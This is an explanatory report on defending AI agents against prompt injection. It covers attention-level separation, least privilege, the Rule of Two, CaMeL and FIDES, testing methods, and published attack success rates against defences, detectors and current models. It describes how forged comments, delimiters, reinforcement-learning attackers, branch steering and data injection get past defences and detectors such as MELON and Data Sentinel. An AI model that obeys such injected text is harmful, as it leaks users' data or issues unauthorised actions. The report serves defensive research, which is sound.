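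Two other designs act on attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) combines role vectors with a learned penalty that makes the model's answer draw less on untrusted tokens. On Llama-3-8B, two white-box attacks succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent without a defence. Turning off the penalty in the finished model raised the success rate of static attacks on SEP from 0.7 to 72 percent, so the model relied on the penalty. A model trained without it might have learned to use the role vectors instead.

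These low rates may not carry over to real applications. In the training examples, Zhang and colleagues labelled only the injected sentence as untrusted and the surrounding document as permitted. The shop's program can't do that because it doesn't know which sentence in an email is hostile. If it labelled the whole email as untrusted, the penalty would also suppress the complaint about the kettle, which the model has to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that their design also suppresses legitimate untrusted content.

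In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) let each attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out this step) learn how much to reduce its attention to untrusted tokens. Some heads can then keep attending to the email while others mostly ignore it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train attacker models that rewrite injections. The best attacker succeeded 97 percent of the time on the undefended gpt-oss-20b, 85 percent with SecAlign's training and 10 percent with the new design. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99, 82 and 1 percent. Attackers trained against the new design rarely succeeded during training and had little to learn from, so a better-trained attacker might succeed more often.

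A white-box attack still succeeded against this design on more than half of the test cases, though reaching a 50 percent success rate took about three times as much computing power as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

ASIDE has had less testing against adaptive attacks. Zverev and colleagues tested it only against static attacks, and the main adaptive results in *Heads of Security* don't include it.

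### Agents, labels and practical use

Zverev and colleagues limited ASIDE to single-turn tasks, in which the roles of instruction and data are clear. Shilov and colleagues later adapted it to gpt-oss-20b and tested it as an agent. The best version completed only 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks without attacks (9.5 percent), compared with 63.2 percent for the original model. In 79 of the tasks it never got a result from a tool, and in one it wrote that it was fetching a to-do list but made no tool call.

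Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, and the team tried eight variants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the damage. In one comparison, after lightweight fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the agent scored 64.2 percent without the rotation and 8.4 percent with it. The rotation therefore seems to have caused the damage, at least when it is added to a finished model that is then trained without tool use. A model trained with rotated embeddings from the start might not have this problem. Zverev and colleagues also suggest combining ASIDE with external protections such as CaMeL.

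All these designs depend on correct labels, and the shop's program might wrongly label a customer's delivery note as trusted text. Zverev and colleagues tested a similar mistake by giving injected text the embeddings reserved for instructions. ASIDE then obeyed that text almost twice as often.

An agent's own writing is harder to label. *Heads of Security* treats everything the model writes as trusted, so if the agent copies a customer's sentence into its notes, the sentence loses its untrusted label. Labelling the notes as data would avoid this, but could make the agent less likely to follow its own plan.

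Developers who run an open-weight model can add such a design if they can modify the model, retrain it and pass the labels through their serving software. Those who use a hosted model depend on the provider for this. Penman wrote in August 2026 that production software normally passes information about sources to the model as tokens. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes stronger separation of instructions and data as a research direction. A provider could be using token labels without announcing it, but the published results all come from open-weight models that researchers modified.

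## Restricting what an agent can do after reading untrusted text

System-level defences are designed on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed, and they use the surrounding software to limit the damage. Developers who use a hosted model can't retrain it or label its tokens, but they decide which tools it can call and what their program does with each call. Those decisions can protect an application even when the model follows the instructions in a forged comment.

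### Removing tools and secrets

The simplest limit is least privilege, the long-standing security rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend it for every agent. An agent should never have more access than the person it works for, and usually it should have less. They also suggest replacing general-purpose commands with narrower ones. For example, the Unix `find` command can also run programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a search tool without that ability.

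The kitchenware shop's summariser needs no tools, so a hostile email could only make it write a bad summary. The agent that answers customers has to look up orders and send replies, but it doesn't need password-reset emails or a general web browser. Keeping credentials out of reach of the GitHub agents' tools would also have prevented the thefts, whatever the models did. The drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

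A program can also limit the agent to tools chosen for each request. AgentDojo includes a defence called the tool filter, in which a model picks the tools for the user's task before it reads any untrusted text, and the program disables the rest. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested the filter on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It stopped every attack but cut task completion from 86.6 to 25.0 percent, a large loss given that the undefended agent had followed only 4.3 percent of the injections. The filter also can't help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user, such as when both want the agent to send an email.

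### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Removing any one part of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and an outward channel) prevents the data theft. According to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the outward channel can take almost any form, including links and images in a reply. Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by closing that channel, but Willison points out that they can't do this for users who complete the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from several suppliers.

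Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens this idea to cover harm that involves no leak, such as deleting files. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

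An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with human approval. In Meta's example of the rule, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), or work in a test environment with no sensitive data (A and C). It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft (A and B).

Most of these options don't suit the shop, because its agent's job is to answer strangers' questions about real orders. The shop could have staff check each draft. It could also limit property B by starting a new session for each customer and giving the agent only that customer's own orders and messages. The sender of a hostile email could then extract little they didn't already know, but they might still get the agent to issue a refund, so refunds would need a separate check.

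The properties can change during a session, but only in one direction. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the open web, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Meta doesn't consider the rule sufficient on its own, partly because a user may approve a harmful action without reading it.

### Approval by a person

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, called human approval the best defence then available but predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, a problem known as approval fatigue. Three years later, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

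In a test with dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6 percent), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), and its performance didn't decline. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default on most of its Claude Code subscription plans. Automated review looks like an improvement on a tired user, but the classifier missed 116 commands, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for more like them.

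Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that people read plans more carefully than individual permission prompts. Users may have rejected some of those plans because they were poor. Still, the contrast suggests that agents should ask for approval rarely, and for a whole plan rather than for each action.

Approval also protects only against dangers the person can recognise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hijacked coding agent can put a dangerous action in code that the developer will run later, instead of requesting it openly.

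### One model with tools and one without

Willison's 2023 post proposed a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that acts. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. If a member of the shop's staff asks for a summary of the latest email, the request proceeds as follows:

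1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the member of staff.

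A forged delimiter in the email can't close a section of the privileged model's prompt, because the email never enters that prompt. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the answer must come from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that it does.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. Injected text could also make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to do something harmful.

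### CaMeL, followed through one request

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich identified a further gap in the two-model design and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) goes through their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model never sees the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. Anyone who can write in the notes might make it return a different address, and the controller would send the document there.

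In CaMeL, the privileged model acts as a planner. It turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, along these lines:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
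```

A special interpreter then runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. A value inherits the tags of whatever went into it, so `address` is tagged as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy for `send_email` might allow messages to addresses the user already trusts and require checking with the user about any other. It could also require that the recipient has permission to read the attachment.

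Now suppose someone has added a forged comment to the notes, with the structure [claim to be the user] [order to send a different file to another address]. Its effect depends on the stage:

| Stage | What the forged comment can do |
|---|---|
| The planner writes the program | Nothing, because the planner sees only the user's request |
| The quarantined model reads the notes | Change the address or document name it returns, but not call a tool |
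| The interpreter tracks the values | Nothing, because the tags come from the interpreter and not from the text |
| The program calls `send_email` | Supply a wrong address, which the policy blocks or refers to the user |

The comment's claim to come from the user has no effect on planning or the policy check. Even if the quarantined model treated the comment as genuine, the program would still contain the same five lines. Of the published defences for agents, this is the closest to a prepared statement, because the program is fixed before the data arrives.

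Even with this protection, the forged comment could make the quarantined model return the name of another document that Bob may read. Bob would then receive the wrong file through an action that the user requested and the policy permits. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but can't add a new one. Protection against wrong values inside the plan depends on the policies.

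CaMeL can also keep the user's notes private from the company that provides the planner. Reading a note is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the user's own computer.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Three research teams reran CaMeL on AgentDojo in 2026 for comparison with their own systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) used all 97 user tasks, *Kairos* (2026) tried three different models, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports on 48 tasks. These are the results, in percent:

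| Rerun | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0.0 | 29.9 |
| *Kairos*, model 1 | 0.2 | 38.0 |
| *Kairos*, model 2 | 0.4 | 40.4 |
| *Kairos*, model 3 | 0.0 | 26.5 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, policies on | Not compared here | 37.5 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but agents using it completed well under half of the tasks. With Progent, a less strict defence that restricts tool calls, agents completed 78.2 and 82.1 percent of tasks with the first two models in *Kairos*, but 11.5 and 5.4 percent of attacks succeeded. With the third model, agents using Progent completed only 31.8 percent of tasks, so CaMeL's low completion rate with that model is due more to the model than to the defence.

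Security policies account for much of the loss in completed tasks. Randori, an agent presented in *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies on, and about as many as CaMeL did with them off. CaMeL's designers had observed that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and suggested asking the user to confirm them. Randori builds such confirmation into the program as endorsement, in which the user vouches for a piece of data. Endorsement recovered many of the lost tasks but reduced security somewhat.

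### FIDES and the price of looking

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before it has read anything. Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner decide one step at a time and look at untrusted text if it has to, but restricts what it can do afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and list the people who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the stricter combination of their labels:

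```
trusted + untrusted                      = untrusted
{Ann, Bob, Cem} + {Bob, Cem, Dee}        = {Bob, Cem}
```

FIDES also labels the conversation with the planner. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted. If the planner opens the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the software blocks most consequential actions from then on. An action that sends data out may still go ahead if every recipient has permission to read that data.

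FIDES also lets the planner get limited information from a text without reading the text itself. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner queries a quarantined model and receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, it requests the details, which are stored in a variable that it passes to the calendar tool without reading. FIDES's labels also record how much information an answer can hold, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email where it would reject free text. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, but it can be wrong, and the user might end up with a false appointment.

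Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks, none did. AgentDojo's automatic scoring reported three successes against FIDES, but on inspection none was a real injection. Without policy checks, 21 attacks got through, because nothing stopped the planner from opening the variables and carrying on. The next table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present, in percent, and the share in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads:

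| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Policy checks alone | FIDES with policy checks | Plan depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Hiding text in variables recovered many of the tasks that policy checks alone had blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised that figure from 41 to 68 percent. Better models won't recover every task, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks these by design, since it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

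A successor called Prudentia, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is designed to ask the user fewer questions. It gives the planner the policies, so the planner can look for a route that complies with them, and lets the planner request endorsement of a whole text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

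Kolluri and colleagues assume that a user who has to step in will spot and stop a malicious action. The 13.6 percent detection rate in the coding test suggests this is optimistic. Endorsement also makes each answer matter more, since a user who overlooks an eleventh, planted job in the email authorises it along with the others. Users may answer more carefully when they are asked fewer questions, but the researchers didn't test this with people.

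### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and choosing a design that prevents untrusted input from triggering a harmful action. Their six patterns include Willison's two models and CaMeL's program:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
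|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
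| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the model with tools handles only variable names | The values in the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The search or action that the request has already set off |

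The shop could use the action selector for routine email. The model would match each message to an action such as "send a link to the customer's latest order", and ordinary code would carry it out. A customer who tried to hijack the model could at worst get the wrong standard reply. However, the agent couldn't handle a question the developer hadn't foreseen.

Map-reduce suits a search for invoices among many files. A separate model instance reads each file and outputs yes or no, so an injection in one file can get that file included but can't change the result for another. If software screens job applications this way, a candidate can't change anyone else's score but may still be able to inflate their own, which is often the attacker's only goal.

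A format meant to block injected instructions must leave very little room for free text. For coding agents, the safest design in the paper has a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that even this is safe, because a 30-character name can still suggest a harmful action.

### Desktops, browsers and teams of agents

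*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and clicking. CaMeL's planner can't look at the screen to decide where to click next, but the paper found that the possible states of the screen are often predictable enough to plan for. The planner writes one long program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a browser that is already open. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, a further check returns yes or no, and the interpreter continues accordingly. The average plan had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo.

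The researchers took 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence. The protected agent completed 31 of them on its first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the higher figure in practice would require a way to identify the successful attempt. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

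A misleading screen can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, and the program may then take a branch that the planner wrote for different circumstances. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to prevent it by comparing the answer with the page's underlying code or with a second model's view, but attacks got past both checks. Policies are also harder to write for a desktop than for email, because the function `send_email` has an obvious meaning, while a click at given coordinates might log in, delete data or open a hostile site.

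Simple tasks on websites are easier to protect. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, where the user wants to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia replaced everything other users had written with variables. No attack succeeded, and the agent never needed approval. Without the defence, between 14.6 and 61.1 percent of attacks diverted the agent, depending on the model and site. These tasks never require the agent to act on what a post says, so the result is close to a best case.

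Google limits Chrome's browsing agent in several ways. A separate model, the alignment critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to 9to5Google, the critic sees only metadata about the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Google also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task, and SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* lists user confirmations as another layer. The website limit is a fixed rule, but the critic relies on a model's judgement and could approve a harmful action that looks relevant.

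Connecting protected agents can remove their protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent coordinated two others, one reading a database and the other sending messages. The coordinator's program inserted a summary of the database into the instruction it wrote for the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so its planner read the untrusted text and added a step that leaked data. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the coordinator's program had joined trusted and untrusted text into one string, as programs did with the earliest prompt templates.

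The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the alternatives, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

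### Harm within the rules

Guaranteeing that an agent obeys its policies does little good if the policies are wrong. *The Same Zero* describes a check on outgoing actions that looked for a destination in fields named `recipient`, `to`, `account`, `target` and `email`. AgentDojo's email tool names its fields `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the check missed them. A developer can avoid this by listing the actual fields of every tool and having the check refuse any call with an unlisted field.

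Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers count this among its main limitations, and Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) raises the same problem, noting that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES depend on specifications that somebody has to supply. Some newer systems generate policies automatically, but if a language model writes them, its mistakes end up in the policies. The shop's developer could write the rules by hand because there are only a few tools, but this would be much harder for a company whose staff connect new tools every week.

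*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked definitions of security for agents that plan before they read. These definitions cover everything a worst-case model might do, which no amount of testing can. But a proof based on them is about a formal description of the agent, so it can't show that a developer has labelled a customer's delivery note as trusted.

Some attacks need no instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes untrusted text that imitates the data around it, so that the agent acts on a false fact. A planner can follow its plan exactly and still fill in the wrong name or amount. *SPILLWAY* (2026) reports that forged metadata of this kind defeats most of the defences tested against it, with CaMeL's strict policy as the exception.

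Policies on tool calls also don't ensure that an answer is true. A hostile email to the shop could make the quarantined model falsely report that a manager has already agreed to a refund. The policy allows the summary to be displayed, and a staff member who reads it might then pay the refund by hand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend showing users which data an answer rests on. The shop could display the original email beside the summary and confirm any promised refund in the order system.

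## Testing defences and comparing training with architecture

Published success rates for defences come from different tasks, attackers and definitions of success, so a developer can't choose a defence by comparing these rates. A better way is to test the application with and without each defence.

### A test for the shop's email agent

Suppose the kitchenware shop's developer is deciding whether to add Spotlighting to the email agent. A test that could settle the matter has six steps:

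1. Choose a harmful outcome that a program can check. For the shop, this could be the agent sending one customer's address to another person, which would show up in the outbox of a test mailbox.
2. Write down what the attacker knows and can see. The safe assumption is that they know the prompt and the defence.
3. Run ordinary work with no attack. Count the tasks the agent completes and the harmless emails that the defence blocks or mishandles.
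4. Run a fixed set of known attacks that includes forged delimiters, forged role markers, forged comments and plain requests.
5. Let testers who know about the defence try to beat it, and let them revise their attempts.
6. Report how often the attacker reaches the goal within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, next to the utility from step 3.

The outcome in the first step should be a real harm, because a model that prints a forbidden word may still refuse to send an email. An automatic grader can also mislead. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their automated attacker learned to produce text that scored well but gave no evidence of the defence's strength. They checked every successful attack by hand.

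The third step should include emails that contain legitimate instructions, such as a customer asking the shop to forward an invoice to an accountant. A defence that has learned to treat every instruction as an attack will fail on these.

Static tests take little effort, and a bad result is enough to reject a defence. A good result only justifies going on to the fifth step. Even a good result there is limited evidence, because someone may still find an attack that works. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try to break their own defence, because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and to make it easy for others to try.

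### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
P = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

At a success rate of 1 percent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same calculation gives these chances for other rates:

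| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate tenfold, the attacker must send about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. That may be enough to protect a small shop, but it is less reassuring for a service that reads millions of web pages.

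Even if 200 independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose an attack always works on one task in a hundred and never works on the others. The average success rate is 1 percent, but repeating the attack on the same task doesn't raise the chance of success. Resending identical text to a model that responds in nearly the same way each time also raises it little. An attacker will do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and worse if the shop blocks their address after three strange emails.

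Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, show how far off the formula can be. On a system with a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86 percent by the tenth attempt and near certainty long before the 200th, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack, while almost every attempt failed in others. A developer therefore has to measure the risk of repeated attacks rather than calculate it from a single-attempt rate.

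### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences using four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human effort. The human attacks came from a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each defence faced the kinds of attack that the researchers thought most likely to work. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

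Nine of the 12 defences can be added to an existing model, and the researchers tested seven of those on AgentDojo. The table shows their results with two models, in percent. "Static" is AgentDojo's standard forged message, and "adaptive" is the automated search, which could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, utility |
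|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74.2 | 75 | 72.2 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75.3 | 47 | 76.3 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73.2 | 69 | 75.3 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39.2 | 81 | 42.3 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39.2 | 49 | 53.6 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72.2 | 75 | 77.3 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 58.8 | 56 | 60.8 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 57.7 | 71 | 66.0 |

The table has no static column for GPT-5 Mini because the static attack never succeeded on it, even with no defence. The adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios, so a developer who ran only the static test would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection.

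The attack success rate rose most for Spotlighting on a model trained with Meta-SecAlign, from 1 percent with the static attack to 99 percent with the search. On three of the four models tested, the search succeeded at least 95 percent of the time against both Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues conclude that these prompt defences add nothing to the security of an undefended model. GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception, since Spotlighting lowered the success rate from 75 to 47 percent. But results varied a lot between searches, and the researchers expect that a larger budget would raise the rate on this model too.

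The defences that rely on training did no better. Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of about 2 percent on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96 percent. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Most of these attacks used text disguised as instructions from the system, so StruQ remained vulnerable to a forged source even though its filter removes forged delimiters. Of the two defences against jailbreaks, Circuit Breakers failed 100 percent of the time and RPO (an optimised addition to the prompt) failed 98 percent of the time.

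The researchers compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Only training that kept generating new attacks made the classifiers meaningfully more resistant, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red follows that approach, so the failure of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign doesn't show that it will fail too.

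Human attackers collectively beat every challenge in the contest, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69 percent of those 29. This comparison favours the humans because it counts a scenario as beaten if any participant succeeded. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. An attacker needs only one success, and even on GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, 0.2 to 0.3 percent of submissions worked.

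Some defences made the attacker use more queries. Among the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37 on Meta-SecAlign and 110 on GPT-5 Mini with MELON. The success rates describe a well-informed attacker, because the search had feedback that a stranger emailing the shop would lack, including the model's output and, for the detectors, a confidence score.

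None of the 12 defences used in-model separation, and none restricted the agent's actions as CaMeL does. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and AgentDojo's tool filter because in most of their scenarios the agent would fix its plan before reading any hostile text, so the attack would be guaranteed to fail. They add that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce utility, and that a fair test would need a different selection of scenarios. The paper provides strong evidence against relying on the defences it tested, but none against architectural defences.

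### Injection detectors

A detector is a separate program, usually a small model, that classifies text as safe or suspicious before it reaches the main model or after the main model responds. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is Google's proprietary service. Detectors appeal to developers because they work with any main model without retraining it.

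PIGuard resisted the adaptive search best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39.2 percent of its tasks with PIGuard, down from 74.2 percent without it. PromptGuard had little effect on utility or on the search's success. The attacks that got through often looked like ordinary business text, such as a note about company policy. A detector strict enough to reject such notes would also reject many genuine ones.

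Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because hostile emails are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90 percent of hostile emails but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the hostile one. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged emails will be an attack, so the staff who review them may stop reading them carefully.

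Data Sentinel and MELON look for signs that untrusted text has taken control of a model, rather than judging the text's wording. Data Sentinel gives a model the text and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't return the key, the program rejects the text. Nasr and colleagues got past this check every time and made the main model do the attacker's task instead of the one it had been given. Its accuracy on the attacker's task was over 80 percent, about the same as an undefended model's.

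MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection rather than the user's request. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search for successful injections succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about MELON and 95 percent of the time with the paper and code. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but a 76 percent success rate is still far too high.

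Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The shop could use one to alert staff to unusual emails, as long as it doesn't rely on the detector to prevent harmful actions.

### Where current models stand

Model makers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These are the main 2026 results, with the number of attempts and the safeguards where known:

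| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | Unclear | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | Unclear | 0.21% |
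| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's indirect attacks | 15 | Unclear | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's indirect attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Attacks on the same Claude model all failed in a coding setting, but most succeeded in a graphical interface. A single attack success rate for the model therefore means little, and the most relevant result for the shop's developer is the one from the setting closest to an email agent. The safeguards around Claude reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, which is useful but leaves most of the risk.

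Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 did better at coding than its predecessor. Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks, compared with 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 percent is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56 percent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more secure.

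OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's on OpenAI's own tests, which use the automated attacker GPT-Red. On attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the failure rate over 15 attempts was only about three times lower. The two tests differ in tasks and scoring, but the gap is what one would expect if a model improves most against the kind of attacker it trained with. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

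Gray Swan's test is harder and more independent, but it isn't fully adaptive either. Its 1,810 attacks came from public contests held between January and April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had revised them against Astra. An attacker who could revise attacks against Astra might succeed more often.

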